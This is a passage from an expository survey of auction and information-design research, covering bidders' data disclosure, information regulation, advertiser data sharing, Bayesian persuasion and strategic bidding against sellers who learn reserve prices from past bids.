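The second construction removes this advantage. The auctioneer computes the auction's outcome in each possible state and averages these outcomes, weighted by her posterior, instead of averaging the values and then running the auction. She can also do this by drawing a state at random from her posterior and running the auction for that state.

In the last example, she would charge the silent bidder 1.37 or 2.68 with equal probability, for an average of 2.02, the same as if he had revealed c.

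In general, for any type that a bidder reports, blurring his data changes neither his average chance of winning nor his average payment, since both are simple averages over the states. It changes only whether he wins in the states where the item is worth most to him. For a bidder who knows the state, let x(θ) be his chance of winning in state θ with a given report, and v(θ) his true value there. Revealing everything earns him more than silence by

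$$E[x(\theta)\,v(\theta)]-E[x(\theta)]\,E[v(\theta)],$$

which is the covariance between winning and value. If he wins more often in states where his value is higher, the covariance is positive and he should reveal.

With Vickrey outcomes and a rival value of $1.00, the $50 advertiser earns $0.75 on average if it reveals its data, as before. If it stays silent, the platform draws a state at random, and half the time it draws the one with the 5 percent chance. The advertiser then wins and pays $1.00 for a user worth $1.50 on average, because the draw doesn't depend on the actual user. Its expected profit is therefore $0.25, and the $0.50 difference is the covariance.

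Wu and colleagues prove that averaging the outcomes of an incentive compatible and individually rational auction keeps bidders truthful under two conditions, information sufficiency and regular values. They add a third condition, regular virtual values, for the Myerson auction.

Information sufficiency requires that whether a bidder wins never depend on anything he doesn't know about his state. Suppose the $50 advertiser can't tell the two kinds of user apart, and the highest rival value is $2.00. Half the time, the platform draws the better state and charges him $2.00 for a user worth $1.50 to him on average. He loses an average of $0.25 per auction and would do better not to take part. Averaging the outcomes penalizes a vague bidder equally whether he is hiding data or has none to reveal.

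Values are regular when every type ranks the states in the same order from worst to best. Without this condition, a bidder could report a type that wins mostly in states that are bad for him, then hide the state to avoid having to take the item in them. Advertisers satisfy the condition because they all prefer a higher chance of a sale, however much a sale is worth to them.

Virtual values are regular if a higher value always comes with a higher virtual value, across both types and states. The example with states A and B violates this. A bidder with the high type could stay silent about the state and report the low type, which wins in state A and loses in state B. He would win half the time, the item is worth 6.25 to him on average, and his expected payment would be 2, so his expected payoff would be 1.125. If he truthfully reported both his type and the state, it would be 0.25.

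When all three conditions hold, the averaged Myerson auction earns the auctioneer as much as she could earn if she observed every state herself. No other mechanism can earn more, because an auctioneer who knew the states could always ignore them.

If the conditions hold and every bidder reveals everything, the two constructions give the same winner and the same expected payment. They differ only in how they treat vague signals. After a vague signal, the auctioneer would earn more from the Myerson auction on expected values, since that is the best auction for her current belief. The averaged version therefore works only if she commits to it in advance.

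### How demanding the conditions are

The advertising case does not always meet the third condition as Wu and colleagues define it, although they claim it does, after ironing the types if necessary. With types uniform between 0 and 1, a type of 1 with c equal to 1 has a value and a virtual value of 1, while a type of 0.6 with c equal to 2 has a higher value, 1.2, but a lower virtual value, 0.4. However, the proof needs only that, for each reported type, a better state does not lower the chance of winning. In the advertising case, a higher c scales up a positive virtual value, and a type with a negative one never wins, so the auction still works.

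If a bidder's value isn't a type multiplied by a probability, ironing may not help. Wu and colleagues leave open whether some version of it would.

Information sufficiency is harder to satisfy. In the example where the chance that a type exceeds t is e^(−t²), the winning types start at 1.37 if c is 1 and at 0.89 if c is 3. If a bidder's type is between 0.89 and 1.37 and he doesn't know which value c takes, he doesn't know whether he should win. When types are continuous and a rival's virtual value is positive, some types always face this uncertainty unless the bidder knows c exactly.

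Wu and colleagues assume that bidders have only evidence about the state. They do so because an auctioneer who knew that bidders observed the state directly could refuse to sell to anyone who left her uncertain. But their best auction for revenue requires bidders to know nearly everything about the state that matters for the outcome. This weakens the revenue result, because the auction applies mostly where the auctioneer could use such threats anyway. For bidders with noisy data, Wu and colleagues have an auction that maximizes welfare but no general answer for revenue.

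### Using one bidder's data to value another

In the Vickrey auction on expected values, honesty is a bidder's best strategy only if the other bidders are honest too. Wu and colleagues show this with three bidders whose types are 100, 1 and 1. Each bidder's value is his type multiplied by a state that is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. The first two bidders always have the same state, and the third has the opposite one.

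Suppose the second and third bidders reveal nothing. If the first bidder also stays silent, the auctioneer estimates every state at 0.5. He wins, pays 0.5 and earns 50 − 0.5 = 49.5. If he reveals his state, she also learns the other two. One of them then has an estimated value of 0.75, which becomes the price, so his average profit falls to 49.25.

His data don't affect whether he wins, but they lead the auctioneer to assign different values to two rivals it would otherwise have valued equally, and he pays the higher of the two values.

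Wu and colleagues propose to forbid this use of data. Under what they call information regulation, the auctioneer commits to estimating each bidder's state from that bidder's signal alone. The first bidder then pays 0.5 whether or not he reveals his state, so he loses nothing by revealing it.

They prove that under this rule, any mechanism that is incentive and information compatible is also truthful in dominant strategies, meaning that honesty and full disclosure are best for a bidder whatever his rivals do. The proof treats a rival who hides his data as one who never had them. The two look the same to the other bidders because the auctioneer may not fill the gap from anyone else's signal. The mechanism already makes honesty best against honest rivals, however much or little they know, so honesty is also best against rivals who hide data. The same argument applies to rivals who lie about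 their types.

The rule doesn't change revenue or welfare if everyone reveals everything, because each bidder's own data already predict his value as accurately as everyone's data combined. It also addresses many advertisers' existing concern that a platform may use their customers' data to help competitors.

This all depends on the assumption that a bidder's own data are enough to estimate its value. In the example of the runner and the cyclist, the second and third advertisers have no data, so only the first advertiser's data can show which of them values the user at $1. Under the rule, the user goes instead to the first advertiser, which values the user at $0.90. Without the rule, the first advertiser would withhold its data and the outcome would be the same. The rule lowers the value of the outcome only when bidders would otherwise have shared their data despite helping their rivals.

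### When sharing helps rivals

Earlier work on advertising suggests that bidders would often share their data. *Value of Targeting* (2014) proves that when two advertisers compete in an auction, each prefers the other to have the targeting data, whether or not it has them itself. *Value of Sharing Data* (Hummel, 2018) gives an example in which one advertiser's value is 1 and its rival's is 0.8, so the first wins and earns 0.2. The rival then learns from shared data that its value is either 1.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The first advertiser loses when the rival bids 1.1 and earns 0.5 otherwise, so its average profit rises to 0.25. The rival's average bid stays the same, but increases beyond 1 do the first advertiser no further harm, while every decrease lowers the price it pays.

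Sharing data can hurt an advertiser that faces two rivals. In Hummel's example, both rivals start with a value of 0.5, and the shared data change each value independently to 0.55 or 0.45. The higher value is 0.55 three-quarters of the time, so the first advertiser pays 0.525 on average instead of 0.5. Information regulation prevents the same kind of loss in the example with types of 100, 1 and 1. According to Hummel, this loss typically requires a winner whose rivals bid much less, close bids from the two strongest rivals, and data that affect those two differently. An advertiser that would have lost the auction without sharing can only gain from sharing.

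Hummel, who worked at Google, then estimated how common such losses would be among the 1,000 largest advertisers in two of its auctions. He tested hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how the shared data might change everyone's bids. Over 98 percent of the advertisers on mobile apps gained in every combination. On Play Search, which can show several ads at once, about 65 percent always gained, and about 90 percent never lost more than 0.1 percent.

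These figures come from assumed effects on bids, not from observing what happened after advertisers shared data. The comparison also favors sharing, because the advertisers he studied could use their own data in bidding only by giving the data to the platform. An advertiser that could target users on its own would have less to gain from sharing.

### Later work on advertisers' reports

Platforms also depend on advertisers to report sales made on the advertisers' own websites. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2024), in *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising*, study advertisers that choose what share of these sales to report. The platform uses the reports to predict each user's chance of buying, and advertisers bid an amount per sale. The share they report depends on when they pay.

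Suppose 2 percent of users who click on an ad buy the product, and the best rival bid is equivalent to $0.50 per click. If advertisers pay per sale, the winner owes $0.50 ÷ 0.02 = $25 for each sale it reports. By reporting only half its sales, it cuts its average payment to $0.25 per click. Once the platform learns from the reports, it lowers its prediction to 1 percent and raises the price to $50 per reported sale, which brings the average back to $0.50. But the advertiser can then gain by reporting even fewer sales. Zhang and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists and conclude that the platform's revenue approaches zero. The argument depends on the platform learning more slowly than advertisers can change their reports.

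If advertisers bid per sale but pay per click, the winner owes $0.50 per click whatever it reports. At the same bid, underreporting only lowers the predicted chance of a sale, which makes the advertiser less likely to win. Reporting every sale and bidding the true profit per sale is a dominant strategy, but it isn't the only one, because an advertiser that reports half its sales and doubles its bid gets the same result. The payment rule therefore removes the reason to underreport without giving advertisers a reason to report everything.

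Wu and colleagues study a different kind of withholding. In their model, the auctioneer interprets a vague signal correctly, so a bidder who withholds data makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, advertisers bias the platform's prediction downward by the same proportion for every user, so the platform can still tell likely buyers from unlikely ones. An advertiser that hid which users had bought would lose that advantage. Zhang and colleagues find that advertisers earn more when the platform predicts each user's chance of buying than when advertisers bid on clicks using their own average.

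The platform earns less from the same two advertisers when predictions are more precise. In a second-price auction with two bidders, revenue is the lower of the two values. Zhang and colleagues compare this to rolling two dice, where each die averages 3.5 but the lower of the two averages 2.53. The platform may still prefer precise predictions if advertisers' higher profits attract one that would otherwise spend its budget elsewhere, since the platform would earn nothing with a single bidder.

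Advertisers may also choose whom to share data with. *Online Advertising, Data Sharing, and Consumer Control* (Johnson, Jungbauer and Preuss, 2023) studies two advertisers that can give data about their website visitors to one of two advertising exchanges. The first exchange may let each advertiser target its rival's visitors, and the second never does. Ad prices are fixed rather than set by auction, so the data cannot affect them.

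Suppose that of 100 consumers, 40 have visited only the first advertiser's website, 40 have visited only the second's, and 20 have visited both. A consumer is worth 10 to an advertiser if she sees only its ad, and 6 to each advertiser if she sees both ads. Each ad costs 1.

- If both share data with an exchange that allows cross-targeting, each reaches all 100 consumers and earns 500.
- If neither does, each reaches only its own 60 visitors and earns 460.
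- If only one does, it earns 300, and its rival, which keeps its own visitors to itself and also targets the other's, earns 640.

Each advertiser therefore withholds its data whatever the other does, and both end up with 460 instead of 500. Shared data also help an exchange find consumers who resemble past visitors, a benefit that Johnson and colleagues include but this example leaves out. If this benefit is large enough, both advertisers share.

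Johnson and colleagues find that weakening advertisers' control over their data can help consumers, who see more relevant ads, and sometimes the advertisers too. They apply this to Topics, a system Google proposed for its Chrome browser that would sort users into interest categories based on their browsing history, without asking each website's permission. Giving consumers the right to opt out of tracking can also help, because advertisers then worry less about losing visitors to rivals and care more about reaching similar consumers.

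A rule like Wu and colleagues' would instead hold both advertisers at 460. In their model, a rival's data add nothing to what a bidder can reveal about his own value, so the rule can ignore them without loss. But in Johnson and colleagues' model, a visit to one advertiser's website is the only evidence that a consumer might buy from the other.

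## How does this relate to Bayesian persuasion and information design?

A lone buyer who commits to a signaling scheme faces a case of the general problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow posed. Their sender chooses a scheme for signaling a state that neither side knows yet. The receiver sees the scheme and the signal, then takes the action that is best for her. Both payoffs depend on the action and the state. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants the right verdict. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, suppose the defendant is guilty with probability 1/3. The prosecutor then does best to claim guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and just under half the time when he is innocent.

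The running example, with a buyer whose value is 1 or 4 with equal chance, has the same structure.

| | Prosecutor and judge | Buyer and seller |
|---|---|---|
| State | Guilty or innocent | Value 1 or 4 |
| Action the sender wants | Conviction | A price of 1 |
| Prior chance of the state that justifies it | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Belief at which the receiver takes it | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| How often she takes it under the sender's best scheme | 2/3 | 2/3 |

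The prosecutor gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, but the buyer gains from the low price only if his value is 4. This difference matters once the receiver can ask questions.

Auctions with committed bidders differ from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model in three ways. First, the bidder learns his value after he commits and then reports it privately to the auctioneer, whereas their sender sends nothing after the signal. Second, an auction usually has several senders, and each signals only about his own value. Third, the receiver chooses a rule that sets the winner and payments for every combination of reports, rather than a single verdict or purchase.

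### When the receiver can ask questions after the signal

*Bayesian Persuasion Followed by Receiver's Mechanism Design* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2022) studies a receiver who can screen the sender after his public signal. She offers a menu of outcomes, and the sender, who by then knows the state, picks one.

The menu is useless if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. A judge who let the prosecutor choose the verdict would learn nothing, because the prosecutor would always choose conviction. Persuasion models often assume this kind of payoff, and in those models it doesn't matter whether the receiver can screen.

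Otherwise it can matter a great deal. In Yamashita and Zhu's example, an investor gains 1 from a good investment and loses 1 from a bad one. A consultant gains whenever the investor invests, but more if the investment is good. Suppose the consultant gets 0.5 from a good investment and 0.25 from a bad one, and the investment is good with probability 0.3.

If the investor can only decide whether to invest, the consultant publishes a report that reveals a bad investment four times in ten. The rest of the time, the report leaves her thinking the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and she invests. If she can offer a menu, he publishes nothing informative, and she lets him choose between "invest, and I pay you nothing" and "don't invest, and I pay you 0.25". He gives honest advice because the payment equals what he would have gained from a bad investment.

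| | Consultant | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| He publishes his best report, and she decides | 0.225 | 0 |
| He publishes nothing, and she offers the menu | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| He publishes everything | 0.150 | 0.300 |

The public signal becomes less informative, but the investor ends up knowing the state. Yamashita and Zhu prove that this holds generally for two states and two actions when payments can go only from receiver to sender, provided that the receiver loses less by paying for an honest answer than by taking the wrong action. Neither side is worse off than under ordinary persuasion, and for some priors both are strictly better off. The sender treats public and private information as substitutes, because he is paid only for the private information.

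The consultant does even better if he can also commit to how much he will learn. Suppose the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Under the menu, he and the investor then each expect a payoff of 0.375. Now suppose he commits to an investigation that proves the investment bad with probability 0.40 and good with probability 0.49, and otherwise leaves a 1-in-11 chance that it is good. The investor has to pay him about 0.27 to keep him from recommending the doubtful investment, and she pays the same when he knows that it is bad. His expected payoff rises to 0.384 and hers falls to 0.351. Yamashita and Zhu count Roesler and Szentes's buyer, who limits what he learns about his own value to get a low price, as a special case of such a sender.

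Screening has the opposite effect on the buyer in the running example. Even a single price is a menu, since the buyer can pay it or leave with nothing. If the seller could not offer this choice and had to name an outcome that he would accept whatever his value, she would charge 1 unless she was sure that his value was 4. He would then reveal nothing and expect a profit of 1.5, and she would earn 1. Because she can offer the choice, she charges 4 if he reveals nothing, and his best scheme gives him only 0.5 while she gets 2. Screening therefore hurts the sender here and makes the public signal more informative.

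The difference comes from what each receiver can do without the sender. The investor can invest without the consultant's agreement, so she has to pay him for honesty. The seller needs the buyer's consent to sell, and the menu lets her risk his refusal.

### Several senders and a whole rule

In ordinary persuasion, the sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions, because he can merge signals that lead to the same action. Dughmi and Xu therefore treat each signal as a recommendation that the receiver must find worthwhile to follow. The same holds for a lone buyer, who can merge signals that lead the seller to set the same price. In the example with values from 1 to 5, the buyer's best scheme used five signals, but the seller's prices after them were 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so three signals would have been enough.

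This simplification fails when bidders compete. When two bidders each have three possible values, each bidder's scheme spreads the auctioneer's belief about him over a continuous range. If he merged two of those beliefs, he would change the auction whenever the auctioneer's belief about his rival lies between them. Neither bidder can simply find the highest point of a concave curve, as a lone buyer does, because his payoff at each belief depends on his rival's scheme.

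A bidder also can't reveal what a rival wants to hide, because with independent values his signal carries information only about his own value. If several prosecutors could investigate the same crime, each could reveal what another wanted to hide.

### Who holds the information

Persuasion is one part of information design. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe the field as the study of how far information alone can influence the players in a game with uncertain payoffs. A mechanism designer chooses the rules and takes what the players know as given, while an information designer does the reverse. When bidders commit to signaling schemes, they choose the information and the auctioneer chooses the rules.

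Bergemann and Morris distinguish literal and metaphorical readings of information design. In the literal reading, someone chooses the information and can commit to that choice. In the metaphorical reading, which they emphasize, an analyst uses the same mathematics to find every outcome that some information could produce. The payoff triangle for a single buyer allows both readings. A data company could use it to find the best market segments for customers, and an economist who doesn't know what the seller knows could use it to bound the possible outcomes.

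Under the literal reading of information design, the designer is an actual party. In an auction, his incentives depend on whether he is a bidder, the seller or an intermediary.

### When the seller informs the bidders

*Signaling Schemes for Revenue Maximization* (Emek, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) studies a seller who runs a second-price auction and knows more about the item than the bidders do. For example, a website may know what kind of user is about to see an advertisement. Suppose there are ten kinds of user and ten advertisers, and each advertiser values one kind at 1 and the others at 0.

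- If the website reveals nothing, every advertiser bids 0.1, and the website earns 0.1.
- If it reveals the kind of user, one advertiser bids 1 and the others bid nothing, so it earns nothing.
- If it groups the kinds in pairs and reveals only the pair, two advertisers bid 0.5 each, and it earns 0.5.

The pairs create competition, but half the time the advertisement goes to the advertiser who has no use for the user. Emek and colleagues prove that a revenue-maximizing scheme can always preserve at least half of the maximum total value.

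The seller's signal changes how bidders bid under fixed auction rules. The seller wants the two strongest bidders to have nearly equal estimates of the item's value, because the lower of the two sets the price. A bidder's signal changes the rules the auctioneer chooses, but not what the item is worth to the bidder. He wants the auctioneer to believe that his value for the item is low.

*Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian, 2026) starts from a 2022 result by Bergemann, Heumann, Morris, Sorokin and Winter. In their model, bidders initially know only the distribution of their own values, and the seller maximizes revenue by revealing low values exactly and pooling high ones. With three bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, she tells each bidder their value if it is below 1/4 and otherwise says only that it is higher. Bidders in the pool bid 5/8, so the price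 is 5/8 when at least two bidders are in the pool, which happens with probability 27/32. Her average revenue is 283/512, or about 0.553, compared with 0.5 if she reveals everything or nothing.

Tian shows that this rule can stop being optimal when bidders can investigate for themselves. A bidder whose value is pooled can't tell whether it is 0.3 or 0.9, so he may pay for an appraisal. For three bidders with uniform values and a quadratic cost of investigating, Tian finds a scheme that earns more than any rule that reveals low values and pools high ones. The seller then also has to consider what bidders will find out for themselves after seeing her signal.

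*Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (Sorokin 2026) solves the seller's problem when each bidder initially knows only an interval that contains his value. With two bidders, the seller does best to reveal nothing more. The price is the lower of the two bids, and further information would lower the expected price by spreading the bids apart without changing their average. With three bidders who initially know only whether their values are in the top quarter of the distribution, she reveals values in the lowest three-eighths, pools those above that but below the top quarter, and reveals nothing more about values in the top quarter.

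A seller can also exploit bidders who don't know how she constructs her signals. In *Optimal Calibrated Signaling in Digital Auctions* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a platform sends each advertiser a private prediction of the chance that a user will click. The predictions must be calibrated, meaning that users would click on an advertiser's ad in a quarter of the cases where it sees a prediction of 25 percent. Advertisers bid according to these predictions.

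Calibration doesn't protect advertisers much, as a small example shows. Suppose a click is worth 1 to each of three advertisers, and a user would click on any of their advertisements or on none, with equal probability. If she would click, the platform gives two advertisers a predicted click probability of 1 and the third 1/3. If she wouldn't, it gives two of them 1/3 and the third 0. The predictions are calibrated, because an advertiser is twice as likely to see 1/3 when the user won't click as when she will. But an advertiser who sees 1/3 wins only when the user won't click, because otherwise two rivals bid 1. The platform earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 on average, although the advertisement is worth only 1/2. Du and colleagues find that the best calibrated scheme can extract the full surplus or more. They also study schemes under which advertisers don't lose money on average.

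### When an intermediary informs the seller

The fully informed intermediary that Alijani and colleagues study could be an advertising exchange that infers what advertisers would pay, while the websites selling the space set the prices. The exchange wants to please the advertisers without reducing the websites' revenue.

Suppose two bidders each have value 1 or 4 with equal chance. If they act on their own, they reveal everything and earn nothing. An intermediary can instead pick one bidder at random, apply the lone buyer's scheme to him, and reveal nothing about the other. If the signal is "pooled", the auctioneer offers the item to the other bidder at 4 and, if he refuses, sells it to the chosen bidder at 1. The chosen bidder's expected profit is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 3 = 1/4, which is all the surplus that would be lost without signals. The auctioneer still earns 3. Before the intermediary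 picks, each bidder's expected profit is 1/8.

Bidders who controlled their own schemes would not keep to this arrangement, because the loser of the draw could win at the low price by disclosing slightly more. The intermediary doesn't care which bidder profits, so it has no reason to start that competition.

An intermediary's advantage shrinks when the bidders differ. For arbitrary independent distributions, Alijani and colleagues prove only that their scheme reaches a fraction of the best conceivable joint profit, and this fraction may fall as the numbers of bidders and possible values grow.

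### Awarding an item and recommending an action

Dughmi and Xu found a formal link between auctions and persuasion. If a persuasion scheme recommends one of n actions that look alike beforehand, designing it is mathematically nearly the same problem as designing an auction that awards an item to one of n bidders.

In their example, a financial adviser advises an investor who is choosing between two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be of type L, M or H, independently of the other. In the short term, L returns 0, M returns slightly more than 1, and H returns 2. In the long term, M returns 1 and the others return nothing. The investor cares only about short-term returns and the adviser only about long-term ones. The average long-term return is 1/3 if the investor has no information, and also if she has full information, because she then buys H whenever she can. The adviser's best scheme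 is to recommend the M stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise to toss a coin. The investor then gets an M whenever there is one, and the average long-term return is 5/9.

The stocks can be treated as two bidders, each of type L, M or H, and a recommendation as an award of the item. Under the same rule, if exactly one bidder has type M, that bidder gets the item, and otherwise a coin toss decides. The rule determines each type's chance of winning, and the investor's beliefs follow from those chances by Bayes' rule.

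| Type | Chance that a bidder of this type wins | Belief about the recommended stock | Belief about the other stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| M | 5/6 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| H | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

If M's short-term return is 1 + ε, the recommended stock returns 1 + 5ε/9 on average and the other returns 1 + ε/9, so the investor follows the advice.

Both problems involve choosing a winner, but their incentive conditions differ. Stocks don't report their types, so the only constraint is that the investor must be willing to follow the recommendation, whereas an auction's rule determines who gets the item but must give bidders a reason to report their types honestly. If L, M and H were increasing values for an item, no payments could make bidders report honestly under this rule, because H wins less often than M.

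The link saves computation. With n stocks and m types, there are mⁿ possible states, but only m numbers are needed to describe the winning chances of identical bidders. The economist Kim Border proved that an auction can achieve these numbers exactly when, for every set of types, the chance that the winner's type is in the set is at most the chance that some bidder's type is. In the example, an M bidder wins 2 × 1/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 of the time, which is exactly how often at least one bidder is type M. Dughmi and Xu use Border's result to compute the best scheme efficiently for any number of identical actions.

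The link fails when actions differ. To decide whether to follow a recommendation, the investor has to know what it implies about the stocks that the adviser did not recommend. With two stocks, she can work this out by subtracting from the prior, as in the table. With three identical stocks, she can infer it from symmetry. With three different stocks, the winning chances don't determine how much a recommendation of the first reveals about the second and how much about the third. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the adviser's best average payoff is then as hard as counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

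Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Alea Iacta Est*, find a similar limit starting from Myerson's auction. They rank bidders by a random score instead of by virtual value, as if each type had its own die to roll. In the stock example, M could draw a number between 1 and 2, and L and H a number between 0 and 1. They prove that such dice can produce any chances of winning that a single-item auction can achieve. For persuasion with different actions, they give an example in which no optimal scheme uses such dice.

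A seller who knows something about the item's quality faces both kinds of incentive condition at once. In *Selling an Item through Persuasion* (Fan and Shen, 2024), each signal names the buyer whom the seller asks to buy. The buyers must report their types honestly, and the one she asks must want to accept. Suppose that quality is 1 or 3 with equal chance, that a single buyer's value is quality times a type uniform between 0 and 1, and that the item is worth 1 to the seller if she keeps it. She asks him to buy only if quality is 3 and his type is at least 2/3, and charges 2. He learns from her request that quality is high. On average she gains 1/6 compared with keeping the item, while the best price would gain her 1/8 if she revealed nothing about quality.

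### What "signaling bidders" means

*Auctions with signaling bidders* (Bos and Pollrich, 2025) uses "signaling" in a different sense. Its bidders care about winning and about what an outsider infers about them from the auction. For example, someone who bids a large sum for a painting or at a charity auction may want others to think he is rich or generous. He knows his type when he bids, and the signal is the bid itself, which he may have to pay. He does not commit to a signaling scheme.

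Bos and Pollrich study a seller who decides how much to publish about the bids, and find that revealing more can lower her revenue. Her revenue depends on what outsiders infer about the lowest type, because that inference sets what the other bidders can get without competing for a better reputation. She earns the most under any rule that lets outsiders tell who bid and who stayed away. Shen and colleagues' "buyer signaling games" have a similar name, but their buyers commit to a scheme beforehand and signal to the auctioneer.

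## Can a bidder be held to a scheme, and what if he cannot?

Few of the ways bidders inform auctioneers bind the bidder to anything like a signaling scheme. Conversion-tracking software comes closest. An advertiser installs code on its website that reports purchases to the advertising platform, and agrees beforehand which events the code will report. The code applies the same rule to every user, whether or not a particular report helps the advertiser in the next auction. But the advertiser can still change the settings, and an advertiser that pays per sale gains by leaving some sales unreported.

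Consultations before spectrum auctions bind bidders much less. Yan cites a request for comments in which the US Federal Communications Commission announced that it would use the answers to set opening prices and decide how much spectrum to clear for sale. A company that answers already has some idea of what the spectrum is worth to it and can write what it likes, so its answer is cheap talk, apart from any attached documents that others can check.

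Takeover auctions involve signed agreements, but these don't cover what a buyer discloses about his value. Quint and Hendricks describe the usual sequence in *A Theory of Indicative Bidding*. The seller contacts many possible buyers, and those who are interested promise to keep this secret and make no unsolicited bids. In return they get confidential information about the company, and then each names a price, or a range of prices, that he expects to pay. The seller typically invites the two or three highest to inspect the contracts and accounts, which can cost a buyer millions, before they make binding offers. A buyer may then offer far less than he indicated, or nothing. About half of US takeovers involve an auction, and nearly all of those auctions use some form of indicative bidding.

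The European rule on sharing information from market consultations binds the public authority, while the bidder remains free to decide what to tell it.

### Where commitment could come from

*Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023) lists possible sources of commitment, including contracts, reputation, algorithms and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). A contract could work for a bidder who doesn't yet know his value. Suppose a licence is worth 4 to a telephone company if demand in a region is high and 1 if it is low, and the two are equally likely. The company hires a consultant to study demand and send the result straight to the auctioneer. If the study detects high demand two times in three when demand is high, and never reports high demand when it is low, the company has committed to the running example's scheme.

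The randomness comes from the study's imperfection, so nobody has to randomize deliberately. Terstiege and Wasser similarly point out that a bidder's value usually depends on many uncertain factors, and that revealing some of them amounts to sending a random signal about the value. But the company must also be unable to order further studies in secret and publish only the ones it likes.

Repeated auctions could also hold a bidder to his scheme. In the running example, the buyer expects a profit of 1/2 per auction under the scheme and nothing without it. When his value is 4 and the scheme calls for "high", he could gain 3 by sending "pooled" instead. If the seller would notice at once and never trust him again, the buyer would keep to the scheme only if each auction mattered to him at least 6/7 as much as the one before. An advertiser that bids thousands of times an hour easily meets this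 condition, but a company that bids for spectrum every few years may not.

The seller can't notice at once, because an honest buyer with value 4 also sends "pooled" one time in three, so she has to track how often each message arrives. "High" should arrive in a third of the auctions, and the buyer should then accept a price of 4. The chance that an honest buyer goes ten auctions without sending "high" is less than 2 percent, so one who never sends it soon looks suspicious. If he sends "high" when his value is 1 to match the expected frequency, he must either refuse the price of 4, which exposes the false message, or overpay by 3. The seller can therefore enforce this scheme without learning his values, provided she knows how often they are high.

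### Committing to a distribution of bids

In many repeated auctions, the seller doesn't know the distribution of a bidder's values, so she estimates it from his past bids and sets his reserve price accordingly. This works if he bids his true value, which is his best choice in each auction on its own. But a bidder who looks ahead knows that his bids now determine his later reserve prices. *Learning in repeated auctions* describes this as a reversal of roles, in which the bidder moves first by choosing a distribution of bids, and the seller responds with the best auction against it.

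*How to manipulate truthful prior-dependent mechanisms?*, by Pingzhong Tang and Yulong Zeng, works out what bidders do when each can commit to a fake distribution, always bidding as if his values came from it. Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller runs a Myerson auction. The first bids honestly, and the second always bids the same tiny amount. The seller concludes that the second bidder's value is always that amount and assigns him a virtual value just above zero. The second bidder then wins whenever the first bidder's value is below 1/2, and pays almost nothing. His expected profit is 1/4, three times what he would earn by bidding honestly.

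The best signaling scheme against the same rival earns him only 7/48, or about 0.146. A signaling scheme can hide information from the seller, but her beliefs still average to the true prior, whereas a bidder who fakes his bids can make her wrong on average. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr study senders who, like this bidder, communicate through actions that directly affect payoffs. They find that a sender who can commit only to messages generally does worse than one who can also commit to his actions.

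Tang and Zeng find an equilibrium where both bidders fake their distributions, and each bids as if his values were uniform between 1/4 and 1/2. A bidder with value v bids (1 + v)/4, so his virtual value is v/2, the same as his bid in an ordinary first-price auction.

| What the two bidders commit to | Auctioneer | Each bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they bid honestly | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Signaling schemes | 0.481 | 0.093 |
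| Distributions of bids | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The auctioneer gains from signaling schemes and loses from fake bids. Her revenue of 1/3 is what a Vickrey auction without a reserve price would earn, and bidders have no reason to fake their bids in that auction because its rules don't depend on her beliefs. When bidders have identical distributions, Tang and Zeng prove that none of the belief-dependent auctions they study earns more than the Vickrey auction once bidders fake their distributions. Terstiege and Wasser give nearly the opposite advice, that an auctioneer should listen to bidders before she settles the rules. The two results are consistent because Terstiege and Wasser's auctioneer already knows the true prior, while Tang and Zeng's has only the bids to learn it from.

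Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, look for bidding rules that a single strategic bidder could use in practice. Consider a second-price auction in which the seller sets a separate reserve for each bidder from his past bids. The item goes to the highest bidder if he meets his own reserve, and otherwise stays unsold. With uniform values, an honest bidder faces a reserve of 1/2. Suppose he instead bids

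$$\beta(v)=\frac{1}{4(1-v)}$$

whenever his value v is below 1/2, and bids honestly above that. The chance that his bid is at least p is now 1/(4p) for any p between 1/4 and 1/2, so every reserve in that range earns the seller the same from him if she considers him alone. He can make her strictly prefer 1/4 with a tiny adjustment. Against one honest rival, his expected profit rises from 0.083 to 0.132, and the seller collects as much from him on average as before.

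This is the equal-revenue distribution that also appears in the lone buyer's best signaling schemes, but here the bidder produces it by overbidding. With a value of 0 he bids 1/4, wins a quarter of the time and loses 1/4 each time he wins. He accepts these losses because overbidding keeps his reserve low when his value is higher. In any single auction where his value is 0 he would rather not bid, so the strategy makes sense only if he expects to keep using it.

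Nedelec and colleagues also train a small neural network to find good bidding strategies in several auction formats. When values are exponentially distributed and the bidder faces one honest rival, the learned strategies raise the bidder's profit by 50 percent in the auction just described and by 113 percent in a Myerson auction. With three honest rivals, the gains are 14 and 67 percent, respectively. In a Myerson auction with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the strategic bidder earns 0.246, close to Tang and Zeng's 1/4.

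The search was difficult because a tiny change in the bids can make the seller's best reserve jump. In one trial by Nedelec and colleagues, it jumped from 0.18 to 0.58 and the bidder's profit fell from 0.14 to 0.09. They avoided this problem by having the network maximize a smoother objective with the same solution. Their gains are for one strategic bidder among honest ones, facing a seller who knows the bidder's distribution of bids exactly and treats those bids as truthful.

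The bidder also has to keep bidding this way after the reserve has come down. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) assumes that he uses the same strategy while the seller is learning and afterwards, because she might notice a change and adjust the auction again. The seller's continued monitoring therefore holds him to the strategy.

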